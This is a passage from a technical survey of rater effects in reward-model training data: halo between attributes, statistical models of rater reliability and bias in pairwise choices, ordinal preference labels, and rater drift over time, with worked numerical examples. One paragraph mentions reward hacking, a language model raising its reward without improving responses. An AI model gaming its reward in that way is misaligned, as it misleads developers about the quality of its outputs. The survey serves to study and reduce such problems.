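They therefore tested a model by Jin and Chiu that sorts raters into two classes. For a normal rater, the log odds of each step up the scale are r − d_i − s_j − τ_ik, where the difficulty d_i and the thresholds τ_ik depend on attribute i. For a halo rater, the log odds are r − s_j − τ*_k, with the same thresholds for every attribute, as if the rater were using one general criterion.

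Eckes and Jin found no clear halo raters in the writing test with 18 raters described earlier. In a second dataset, where 12 raters scored nine criteria, the model gave three raters a probability of at least 95% of belonging to the halo class. However, it fitted neither dataset better than the basic model did, and using it moved examinees by only about one place in the rankings. Each rater in the second dataset had scored only about 30 essays, and the criteria were similar in difficulty, so the data provided little information for identifying halo raters.

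The model also tests for only one form of halo. Suppose a rater always scores accuracy one point below fluency but bases both scores on a general impression. This rater treats the attributes as differing in difficulty, so the model could classify the rater as normal, even though the accuracy score contains no separate information. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends the approach by using the time raters take, which is easy to record.

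### Style and judged accuracy

Experiments can reveal a halo that all raters share, because they vary the response instead of relying on differences between raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write in a cautious or an assertive style. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the responses. The researchers checked some of the responses themselves, because a change of style might also change the facts. The table shows the share of responses marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

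| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their own ranking is uncertain, but the gap for assertive responses is far too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers may simply have found confident claims more believable. But they also missed more of the repetition in assertive responses. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of these responses and the crowdworkers in 1.2%, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% for ordinary responses. Confidence shouldn't make repetition harder to notice, so this looks more like the effect of a general impression.

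Complex language had a less consistent effect. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex responses as in simple ones, but missed most of the repetition in the complex ones.

Hosking and colleagues also showed annotators some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These should have contained as many factual errors as other responses, and annotators had instructions to judge facts separately from relevance. They still marked the irrelevant responses as factually wrong more often. They also marked them as self-contradictory more often, although whether a response contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Some annotators may have marked a summary wrong to be safe because they hadn't seen the article and couldn't check it, but that wouldn't explain the extra contradictions.

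### Collecting cleaner scores

The cheapest remedy is to have the same rater score a whole batch of responses on one attribute before returning to the batch for the next. Separate passes probably reduce halo without removing it, because the rater may remember the first impression or form it again. Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* compared standard, reverse and random orders in essay marking, and the nursing review cites it as showing that the order of attributes influences halo. Randomising the order prevents the same attribute from always being scored first and influencing the later scores.

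Separate passes work better if the form also hides information. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a text-generation competition in which crowdworkers rated naturalness without seeing the facts that the text was supposed to convey. Factual errors in the text could therefore hardly affect the naturalness scores. Hiding the prose from raters who are judging accuracy is harder, because they need to read at least some of it.

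A further step to reduce halo is to have a different rater score each attribute. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers had four groups of raters each score one attribute of the same essays, while a fifth group scored several. They found evidence of halo when one rater gave several scores, and at best two distinguishable factors in the analytic scores. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that overall scores correlated more strongly with marked errors when the same people did both the scoring and the marking, though looking for errors may also have led them to weigh errors more heavily.

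If one group of raters scores only accuracy and another scores only fluency, rater severity can't be separated from attribute difficulty. Raters can instead rotate, scoring accuracy for some responses and fluency for others, but never both for the same response. The main drawback is the added reading time, because four people must read each response to score four attributes.

Using different raters for different attributes makes the scores' errors more independent, but the person scoring accuracy still reads the response's elegant prose. To check accuracy separately from the prose, one person can list the response's claims as plain statements, and another can look them up without seeing the original. This is a stronger check than letting raters look things up as they score the response. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the annotators still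 missed most of the errors. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues also encouraged internet searches, but they replaced the attribute scores with one overall preference and a short justification. This avoids halo between attributes, but if good prose makes false claims look true, the prose will also affect the overall preference.

A developer can use manipulated responses to measure the size of the shared effect. The developer writes four versions of an answer, combining correct or wrong facts with fluent or clumsy prose, and shows each rater only one. Suppose the average accuracy scores are as follows.

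| Facts | Fluent prose | Clumsy prose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Wrong | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Fluency adds 0.5 points to a correct answer's accuracy score and 2 points to a wrong answer's, so fluent prose reduces the penalty for being wrong from 4 points to 2.5. With 100 questions and a random error of one point per score, each difference between two cells has a standard error of 0.14, so the test is sensitive. Changing the prose without changing the facts is the hard part, and it requires small edits and a second person to check them.

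### Reward models with several outputs

Some reward models predict several attributes at once. The *HelpSteer2* models use one neural network with five outputs, or heads, each trained to match the annotators' scores for one attribute. For further training, Wang and colleagues combined three of them into a single reward:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If the training scores contain halo, the correctness head learns it. Suppose annotators' correctness scores rise by 0.3 points for every extra point of coherence, with the facts unchanged. An extra point of coherence then adds 0.45 to the reward directly and another 0.24 through correctness. The effective weight of coherence is 0.69, about 50% more than its weight in the formula, so the language model gets a larger reward for polished writing than the developer intended.

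Taking a weighted sum of the heads' scores doesn't average out these errors. If one impression raised all three scores by a point, the sum would be off by 1.9 points, compared with typically 1.1 if the one-point errors were independent. The weights also become hard to estimate. In a regression on helpfulness and correctness, a correlation of 0.94 between them makes the standard errors of their weights about three times as large as if the two were uncorrelated.

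Extra attributes may therefore add little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored higher on the benchmark RewardBench, at 93.0 against 92.4, and didn't need a weighted sum of attribute scores. The difference is small, and halo is only one possible reason for it.

Some evidence also favours using several heads. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one head on comparisons and others on attribute scores, all sharing one network. A language model trained with these rewards on unfamiliar kinds of prompts was less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the responses. But they judged whether the responses had improved with a larger reward model trained on preference data, so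 any bias towards fluent prose in those preferences would have counted as quality.

Their theoretical argument assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with the overall reward. Halo makes this assumption easier to satisfy, even if the heads have learned nearly the same thing. Developers can test the heads directly on the four versions of each manipulated answer. The correctness head's score should drop when the facts are wrong and stay about the same when only the prose changes.

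## Estimating how reliable each rater is from pairwise choices

Severity and halo effects matter most for ratings. Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, where a rater's severity cancels out. Researchers model reliability in these choices more often than any other rater effect. Their methods compare each rater's choices with scores inferred from all raters' choices, and give less weight to raters whose choices don't fit those scores.

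### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that a rater sometimes gives the reverse of a sound answer. If Δ is the quality of A minus the quality of B, rater j picks A with probability

P_j(A preferred to B) = q_j σ(Δ) + (1 − q_j) σ(−Δ)

A rater with q = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with q = 0.5 guesses, and one with q = 0 always reverses the answer.

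Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead assume that every rater perceives quality with some random error, and that unreliable raters make larger errors. Their heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model uses the reliability parameter a_j introduced earlier:

P_j(A preferred to B) = σ(a_j Δ)

Suppose the gap is 1. A rater with reliability 1 picks A with probability 0.731, and a rater with reliability 0.25 picks A with probability 0.562. The statistical information that one choice provides about the gap is a² P(1 − P), which is 0.197 for the first rater and 0.015 for the second. A developer would therefore need about 13 choices from the second rater to learn as much about the gap as from one choice by the first.

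The two formulas can give the same probability at one gap but different probabilities at others. For example, a Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.63 also picks A 56% of the time when the gap is 1.

| Quality gap | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.25 | Crowd-BT, q = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 92% | 63% |

The rater with a reliability of 0.25 misses small differences but notices large ones. The Crowd-BT rater behaves exactly like someone who judges properly 26% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so an obvious difference makes their choices only slightly more accurate.

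Crowd-BT is also less sensitive to occasional slips. If a good rater misclicks on a pair with a gap of 6, the heterogeneous model with a reliability of 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.2%, and a few such slips sharply lower the estimated reliability. Crowd-BT with q = 0.95 gives the same slip a probability of 5%. However, Jin and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT, unlike their model, doesn't extend easily to rankings of more than two items, such as those the InstructGPT contractors produced.

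### Estimating rewards and reliabilities in turn

To judge the raters we need the rewards, and to weight the raters' choices when estimating the rewards we need their reliabilities. Finding the best rewards for fixed reliabilities is an easy (convex) problem, and so is finding the best reliabilities for fixed rewards, but finding both at once is not. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate between small adjustments to each. BoRaEM, the method that Shejole and colleagues propose, fits the same formula but solves each half exactly:

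1. Start with every reward at 0 and every reliability at 0.8.
2. Give each comparison a weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), where η is the rater's current reliability times the current reward gap. The weight is 0.25 when the model predicts a toss-up and falls to 0.12 when η is 4. These weights replace the logistic curve with a least-squares problem.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve for the rewards, weighting each comparison by κ times the square of the rater's reliability.
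4. Hold the rewards fixed and set each rater's reliability to ½Σd / (Σκd² + 1), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.
5. Rescale the rewards, and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The published pseudocode puts step 4 before step 3. If every reward is 0, that order would set every reliability to 0 and the estimates would never change.

The 1 added in step 4 comes from a prior distribution that pulls reliabilities towards zero. If a rater picks the better response in 8 out of 10 pairs, all with a reward gap of 1, the estimated reliability is 1.39 without the prior and 0.90 with it. After 80 correct choices out of 100, the estimate with the prior is 1.31. Someone who guesses has a reliability of zero, so new raters count for little until they have made many choices. Partial pooling towards the group average would treat them as typical raters,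 which seems a better assumption for a workforce that has passed a screening test.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round gets close to the best solution for that round, though not to the best solution overall. The proof also requires the number of comparisons to be proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. Their largest real dataset has 37 million rater-item pairs but only 250,249 comparisons, so the guarantee offers little assurance for that dataset.

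### How much accuracy improves

Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 people compared photographs of faces and said who looked older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the estimated scores ordered correctly, based on the real ages of the people photographed or the passages' standard reading levels.

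| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry, small steps | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling rater reliability gains only 0.2 percentage points on face ages, compared with 1.5 to 2 points on reading passages. The face dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy comparisons with large age gaps, so few bad raters remained. Some faces also look older than they are to everyone, and no weighting of raters can correct that. BoRaEM's main advantage over the older way of fitting the same formula is speed. It took 7 seconds on the faces instead of 83.

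The gains became large when the team added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all raters. Some guessed, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately chose the wrong face. Plain Bradley-Terry got much worse, while the reliability models still performed well. Deliberate reversal does the most damage. If 56% of raters have a reliability of 1, a plain fit shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.53 when the rest guess, and to 0.11 when they reverse their choices. A model that allows negative reliabilities can recover the information in those reversed choices.

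When there are no adversaries and few comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry can do better than models that estimate each rater's reliability. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 raters with reliabilities between 0 and 1. In the sparse simulations, where each rater made about four choices, Bradley-Terry ranked the items more accurately than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT. Four choices give almost no information about a rater's reliability, so the estimated weights mostly add noise.

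Preference datasets are often nearly as sparse. For a rater with a reliability of 1 who judges pairs with known gaps of 1, the 25 or so choices of a typical *HelpSteer3-Preference* annotator estimate the reliability with a standard error of 0.45, barely enough to tell a good rater from a poor one. The 184 choices of a typical MultiPref annotator reduce this to 0.17. Comparisons per response can also be scarce. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, but many chatbot responses appear in only one. If every response had a freely estimated score, a suitable gap between scores could always explain a single comparison, which would then provide no information about the rater. A reward model avoids this because it scores all responses with one network, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar responses.

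### Chatbot rankings, position and group bias

The paper *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the heterogeneous formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the votes into one score per chatbot and uses a single constant for how strongly a score gap affects the chance of winning. *am-ELO* gives each rater a separate constant, which it calls discriminative ability. This is the same as the reliability parameter.

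The team kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 raters and 4,321 of the original 33,000 votes. Modelling these raters raised the AUC for predicting votes from 0.750 to 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team corrupted some raters' votes, nearly all of those raters got negative reliability values. The paper therefore recommends warning or excluding raters whose values are negative or very low.

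Estimating rater reliability from pairwise choices would be risky on a real leaderboard, because each chatbot has one score for all prompts. A programmer who votes only on code may rightly prefer a chatbot that ranks low overall, and would then look unreliable because of the prompts they chose.

A single reliability parameter also can't show what an unreliable rater is responding to. FactorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, adds features that shouldn't affect the choice, such as position on the screen:

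P_j(A preferred to B) = g_j σ(Δ) + (1 − g_j) σ(t_j x)

Here g_j is the probability that the rater judges on quality, x is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and t_j is the strength of the rater's habit. Suppose a rater judges on quality 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first response with probability 0.9. If A is better by 1, this rater picks it 80% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second.

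Crowd-BT would detect only a weak overall tendency to choose A. FactorBT can extract more information, because a choice against the rater's habit is better evidence of which response is better. This rater is 2.4 times as likely to pick the second response when it is better by 1 as when it is worse by 1. For the first response, the ratio is only 1.5. The developer has to name the irrelevant features in advance, which is easy for position but harder for length, since a longer answer may be more complete.

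BARP, the model of group bias that Ferrara and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this formula:

P_j(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + θ_j [G(A) − G(B)])

G is 1 for items in the group and 0 for others. Suppose a rater has a bias of −0.8 against answers in a regional dialect. If answer A is better by 1 and only A is in the dialect, the rater picks it 55% of the time, compared with 73% if both answers are in the dialect. A reliability parameter would lower the weight of all this rater's choices, including those between two dialect answers, where the rater is as reliable as anyone else.

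In tests by Shejole and colleagues, FactorBT scored 79.16% on faces and 69.47% on passages, close to the reliability models. BARP scored slightly lower, at 79.08% and 68.19%, and did badly when spammers were added because it has no parameter for carelessness.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Developers who collect labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" often convert them to numbers chosen by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences.

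In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Training then aims for a preference probability of 0.75, which is equivalent to a reward gap of 1.10. In their experiments, finer scales gave more accurate reward models, and including some ties helped. The method assumes that annotators' labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the response. One annotator's exaggeration therefore cancels out if others understate their preferences equally, but a habit that most annotators share would distort the rewards.

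Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the conversion from the data. They use ordinal regression, which divides the range of possible reward gaps at thresholds ζ_k:

P(label k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − Δ)

The table shows the labels two raters would give when A is better by 1. The decisive rater's thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the cautious rater's are −4, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.

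| Label | Decisive rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 27% | 5% |
| A slightly better | 35% | 33% |
| Tie | 20% | 55% |
| B slightly better | 13% | 7% |
| B much better | 5% | 1% |

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, so its advantage in ranking responses is modest. It was much better at predicting preference strength. On held-out HelpSteer2 data, 72.5% of its predictions were within one level of the annotators' label, compared with 48.7% for the best older method with thresholds fitted afterwards.

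The paper also reports that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87% compared with plain Bradley-Terry. Part of this drop may be due to scale, because the training penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep the rewards small too. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't depend on scale, fell by 35%, from 433 to 282.

This model gives all annotators the same thresholds. It would therefore treat "slightly better" as evidence of the same gap whether it came from the decisive rater or the cautious one. But the cautious rater uses "slightly better" for gaps from 1.5 to 4, and the decisive rater would call much of that range "much better". Separate thresholds ζ_jk for each rater would correct this, just as separate thresholds in a Rasch model reveal centrality. On a seven-level scale, symmetric thresholds add three parameters per rater, so estimating them from 20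 or 30 judgements per rater would require strong partial pooling. A simpler option is one multiplier per rater that stretches or compresses the common thresholds.

Thresholds also affect estimates of reliability. If a developer drops the ties, 83% of the cautious rater's remaining choices favour A, compared with 77% of the decisive rater's. The cautious rater would look more reliable, although both see the gap equally clearly, so it is better to keep ties in the model. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps them when modelling 35,639 human comparisons of emotion in videos. In its model, each rater either follows a three-way choice between A, B and a tie, or picks one of the three at random. All raters share one margin for ties, so a careful rater who often answers "tie" can still look like a guesser.

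### Careful raters with minority values

All these reliability estimates assume that disagreement with the fitted rewards is error. That is reasonable for simulated spammers and for ages and reading levels, which have known answers, but comparisons of chatbot responses often have no known answer. Bugakova and colleagues acknowledge that a minority may prefer a different document without being spammers or malicious. *am-ELO* also notes that its parameter mainly captures discrimination and consistency with other annotators.

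Suppose 100 equally careful raters compare answers. Half of the pairs contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, and every rater favours the correct answer by 1. The other half contrast a detailed answer with a short one. Seventy raters favour the detailed answer by 1, and thirty favour the short answer by 1. The heterogeneous model fits best with a reliability of 1 for the seventy raters and 0 for the thirty. The thirty look like guessers overall because they agree with the majority's rewards on half of the pairs and oppose them on the other half.

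Plain Bradley-Terry gives the detailed answers a reward advantage of 0.37, which reflects the split in opinion. The reliability model gives them an advantage of 1, the same as if the thirty raters had been left out. It also discards those raters' choices about facts, which were as good as the other raters'.

The next table covers different shares of pairs on which a minority rater's values conflict with the majority's, with the rewards fixed at the majority's values.

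| Pairs with conflicting values | Choices that agree with the majority's rewards | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1 |
| 25% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 38% | −0.47 |

In the last row, the model reverses all the rater's choices, so when the rater picks a correct answer over a wrong one, the choice counts as evidence for the wrong answer. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) allows only positive reliabilities, which would prevent the reversal but still leave the rater with almost no influence.

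In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, a rater who reversed half of their choices at random ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly above it. A careful rater who disagrees on a predictable half of the pairs would get about the same value, so the trust value alone isn't enough to distinguish the two raters.

Hidden repeats, in which a rater sees the same pair twice without being told, can distinguish careful raters from guessers. On pairs where a rater sees a gap of 3 in either direction, a careful rater will make the same choice twice about 91% of the time, while a guesser will do so 50% of the time. This comparison requires no assumption about which response is better.

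Estimating reliability separately for different kinds of pairs also helps. A rater with a reliability of 1 on factual questions and −1 on questions of style isn't careless. Developers with enough data can also estimate each rater's reliability and feature preferences together. In the example with 100 raters, adding amount of detail as a feature would restore the thirty raters' reliability to 1 and show that they prefer short answers. If the developer leaves out the relevant feature, the model will still treat a rater's preference as unreliability.

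## Tracking changes in raters over time

The models described so far give each rater one severity, one reliability and one set of preferences for a whole project. Any of these can change over weeks or months. The responses being rated usually change too, because developers collect new judgements on the outputs of their latest language model, which improve as training goes on.

To tell the two kinds of change apart, a developer has to show raters some of the same material at different dates.

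| What has changed | Ratings of the same responses | Choices between the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | All move up or down | No change |
| Reliability | Scatter more or less | More or fewer reversals, in both directions |
| Scale use | Good and poor responses move closer or further apart | No change |
| Valued features | Move for responses with the feature | Move towards or away from the feature |
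| Only the new responses | No change | No change |

### How better responses hide growing severity

Suppose the same raters score new responses from 1 to 7 every month, along with a hidden set of anchor responses that averaged 4 in January.

| Month | True average quality | Average rater offset | Average rating of new responses | Average rating of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
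| March | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| May | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Without the anchors, the developer sees an average of 4.0 every month and concludes that training has stalled. Comparing the raters with one another doesn't help, because they all became harsher together. The anchors' average rating has fallen by a point since January, so the May responses would have averaged about 5.0 by January's standard.

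Drift also affects preference pairs built from ratings. When one rater scores both responses, severity cancels only if the rater was equally severe each time. If the rater became one point harsher between January and May, a response scored in May would tie with a January response that was a point worse. Asking the rater to compare the two responses directly in May would avoid the problem.

Ratings have also shifted in speech synthesis, where listeners rate artificial voices from 1 to 5. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners re-rate systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) reports that the three older systems kept their order but their scores fell by a full point. Cooper and Yamagishi also ran new tests on only the best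 half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of a set of 187 systems. In each test, at least one system's score fell by about a point, and the largest drop was 1.28. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the samples.

Each test used different listeners, so these drops are not drift within one person, but a rater who sees better and better responses goes through the same change of context. Scores fell most for systems near the bottom of each test and rose slightly for some of the best, so adding one constant to all later scores would overcorrect the best responses. Anchors at several levels of quality would show how much to correct scores at each level.

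This change is an error if a 4 should mean the same in May as in January, but not if the instructions tell raters to judge responses against what current chatbots can do.

### Models of changing severity

The simplest extension of the many-facet Rasch model adds a severity for each period, s_t, which all raters share. For responses scored on one attribute, the log odds of score k over the score below it become

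log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = r − s_j − s_t − τ_k

The model s_j + s_t adds the same period effect to every rater's severity, so it can't capture one rater becoming harsher while another becomes more lenient. Estimating a separate severity s_jt for each rater in each period solves this problem, but leaves few ratings for each estimate.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the periods. Each rater's severity follows a random walk, starting from the previous period's value:

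s_jt ~ Normal(s_j,t−1, σ_j)

The standard deviation σ_j measures how much rater j drifts. The analyst chooses a smoothing prior on σ_j to reflect how much drift they expect. Uto's default is a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.14, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Uto's model also gives each rater separate thresholds and multiplies the log odds by 1.7, a conventional scaling constant.

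Suppose a rater's severity was 0 last week, and this week's ratings alone suggest 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If σ_j is 0.1, the model estimates this week's severity at 0.06, treating most of the apparent change as noise. If σ_j is 0.3, the estimate is 0.30, and if σ_j is 1, it is 0.55. The estimates will therefore hide real changes if the prior makes σ_j too small, and make steady raters look erratic if it makes σ_j too large.

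In Uto's simulations, when every rater scored every essay, the typical error in severity was 0.165 with the random walk and 0.244 without it. With two raters per essay, the errors were 0.277 and 0.401. The simulations favoured the random-walk model because they generated severities from the same kind of random walk, but it also fitted real essay marks better than the model without one. Its error was still 0.43 with only about four essays per rater in each period, and fell to 0.29 with about twenty.

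The real marks came from ten raters who scored 134 essays in random order over four days, and five more who followed special instructions. The severity of a rater Uto told to become harsher rose from −1.19 to 0.32, while that of a rater told to become more lenient fell from 0.73 to −0.03. Among the ten ordinary raters, the largest range in severity was 0.58, and most changed very little.

Before using the model during training, developers need to give each month's responses their own average quality. Uto gives all essays the same prior distribution of quality, which is reasonable because each rater saw a random quarter of the essays each day. But if responses improve from month to month, a model with that prior will attribute some of the improvement to raters becoming more lenient. Monthly averages avoid this, but then only anchors can distinguish a rise in quality from a fall in every rater's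 severity.

### Evidence of drift in human annotators

The best evidence on changes within a session comes from CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. If every worker's accuracy had stayed at the overall average of 95%, chance would have produced about one such drop. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks.

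The 18 workers did not all decline in the same way. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered, so comparing the two halves is a poor guide to when this worker's answers were usable.

Mou and colleagues also built a system that either classifies an image itself or asks a simulated worker. Accounting for changes in the worker's reliability raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. However, the researchers based the simulated workers on three people chosen for their marked drift. Only 0.7% of all workers had drops this large, although the sessions were short and the task was easy.

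Raters may drift more in longer projects. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana. Agreement (Randolph's kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Neither the students' speed nor the length of the tweets explained the fall.

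The students also repeated the same label in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling with little thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. But given the dataset's overall mix of labels, tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix could explain much of the increase.

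Abdulmumin and colleagues put more weight on timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. But the early batches had the shortest gaps and came soonest after training. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working together, although the software hid their labels from one another. A fall in agreement also doesn't show which student's labelling changed.

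Having raters relabel some items without telling them can show whether their standards have shifted. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether uses of a stock phrase in scientific papers were annoying, and each unknowingly relabelled 80 items. They gave the same label 61 and 67 times, with no clear movement towards or away from "annoying". However, one researcher labelled 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. So few items were annoying that 80 repeats could easily miss a change of that size, but the rise could also be chance. The other researcher felt more and more annoyed but labelled phrases annoying at a steady rate, so raters' own impressions of drift may be unreliable.

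Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite experiments by Levari and others in which people widened a category as examples of it became rare. A rater checking for factual errors might likewise start flagging trivial imprecision once a chatbot makes few serious mistakes.

Public preference datasets rarely allow tests like these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that they often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of breaks, workload or earlier material. Even in PRISM, which has both identifiers and times, a change in scores may reflect different conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings of similar prompts in PRISM, but these do not by themselves show a trend.

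### Strain that raters share

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that validate the user's feelings first and delay practical advice. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ.

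Suppose rested raters would split evenly between two responses, 20% of judgements come from strained raters, and δ is 15 percentage points. Raters then prefer the validating response 53% of the time, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't bring this back to 50%. The reward gap is 0.12. If the penalty β in later training is 0.1, the language model's odds of giving the validating response over the other rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

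This happens even if the raters' errors are independent. If raters who work together also make correlated errors, the average shift is the same but harder to measure. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such an effect. Their numbers are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference ranking. They propose an audit that would give chatbots 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how much and how early the responses validate feelings. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. They acknowledge that it would test the measurements but could not show that strained raters caused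 any difference.

They also suggest controlled studies of raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. Giving both groups the same anchor pairs would test this directly. Because the pairs are fixed, they would reveal a shared change in the raters, though not a constant shared bias.

If rested raters reject the choices they made under strain, modellers can reasonably treat the change as error. This is less clear for prompts from distressed users, since a rater under strain might be a better judge of what such users find comforting.

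### Monitoring raters

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against annotator drift. One way to organise them is as follows.

1. In the first week, have every rater judge anchor responses of varied quality, and anchor pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as length.
2. Mix anchors and hidden repeats into ordinary work every week. Replace anchors that raters may have begun to recognise, and use the old and new sets together for a while so that their scores stay linked.
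3. Subtract each anchor's first score from its latest score, and average the differences for each rater and for the whole group.
4. Investigate any average more than three standard errors from zero.

If a rating has a random error of one point, a change in one rater measured on 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.32, so a control limit of three standard errors is 0.95 points. For the average of 20 raters, the limit is only 0.21 points. The group check is therefore much more sensitive, but it detects only changes that many raters share. Checking 20 raters every week for 50 weeks would produce about three false alarms with these limits, compared with about 45 with limits of two standard errors.

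The next table gives the number of judgements needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level.

| Change | Material | Judgements per period |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rises by half a point | Anchor responses | 63 |
| Gap between good and poor responses shrinks by one point | Anchor responses, half good and half poor | 63 |
| Same choice on repeats falls from 80% to 70% | Hidden repeats | 290 |
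| Choice of the longer response rises from 50% to 60% | Anchor pairs of equal quality | 385 |

One rater could supply 63 anchor ratings in about three weeks. Detecting changes in reliability or preferences requires more judgements, so a developer will usually have to pool raters or wait longer.

A change in a rater's judgements may come from a change to the guidelines or the interface that week, which is worth checking first. If the rater has stopped following the guidelines, retraining can improve future judgements but doesn't repair old ones. If the rater's severity or use of the scale has changed, adjusting by period can repair old ratings, because they still contain information about quality. If reliability has collapsed, as it did for the CIFAR-10H worker after 120 images, the ratings contain little information to recover, and the developer should discard or replace those made since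 the last good check, which will be fewer if checks are frequent.

If the guidelines changed, the old judgements may accurately reflect a standard the developer no longer wants. A rater may also change for good reason without new instructions, for example by becoming stricter after learning that a chatbot often invents citations. The developer can then write the stricter standard into the guidelines for everyone.

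### Training on judgements from different periods

Adding time to the earlier model of comparisons gives

P_jt(A preferred to B) = σ(a_jt [r(A) − r(B)] + w_jt·[f(A) − f(B)])

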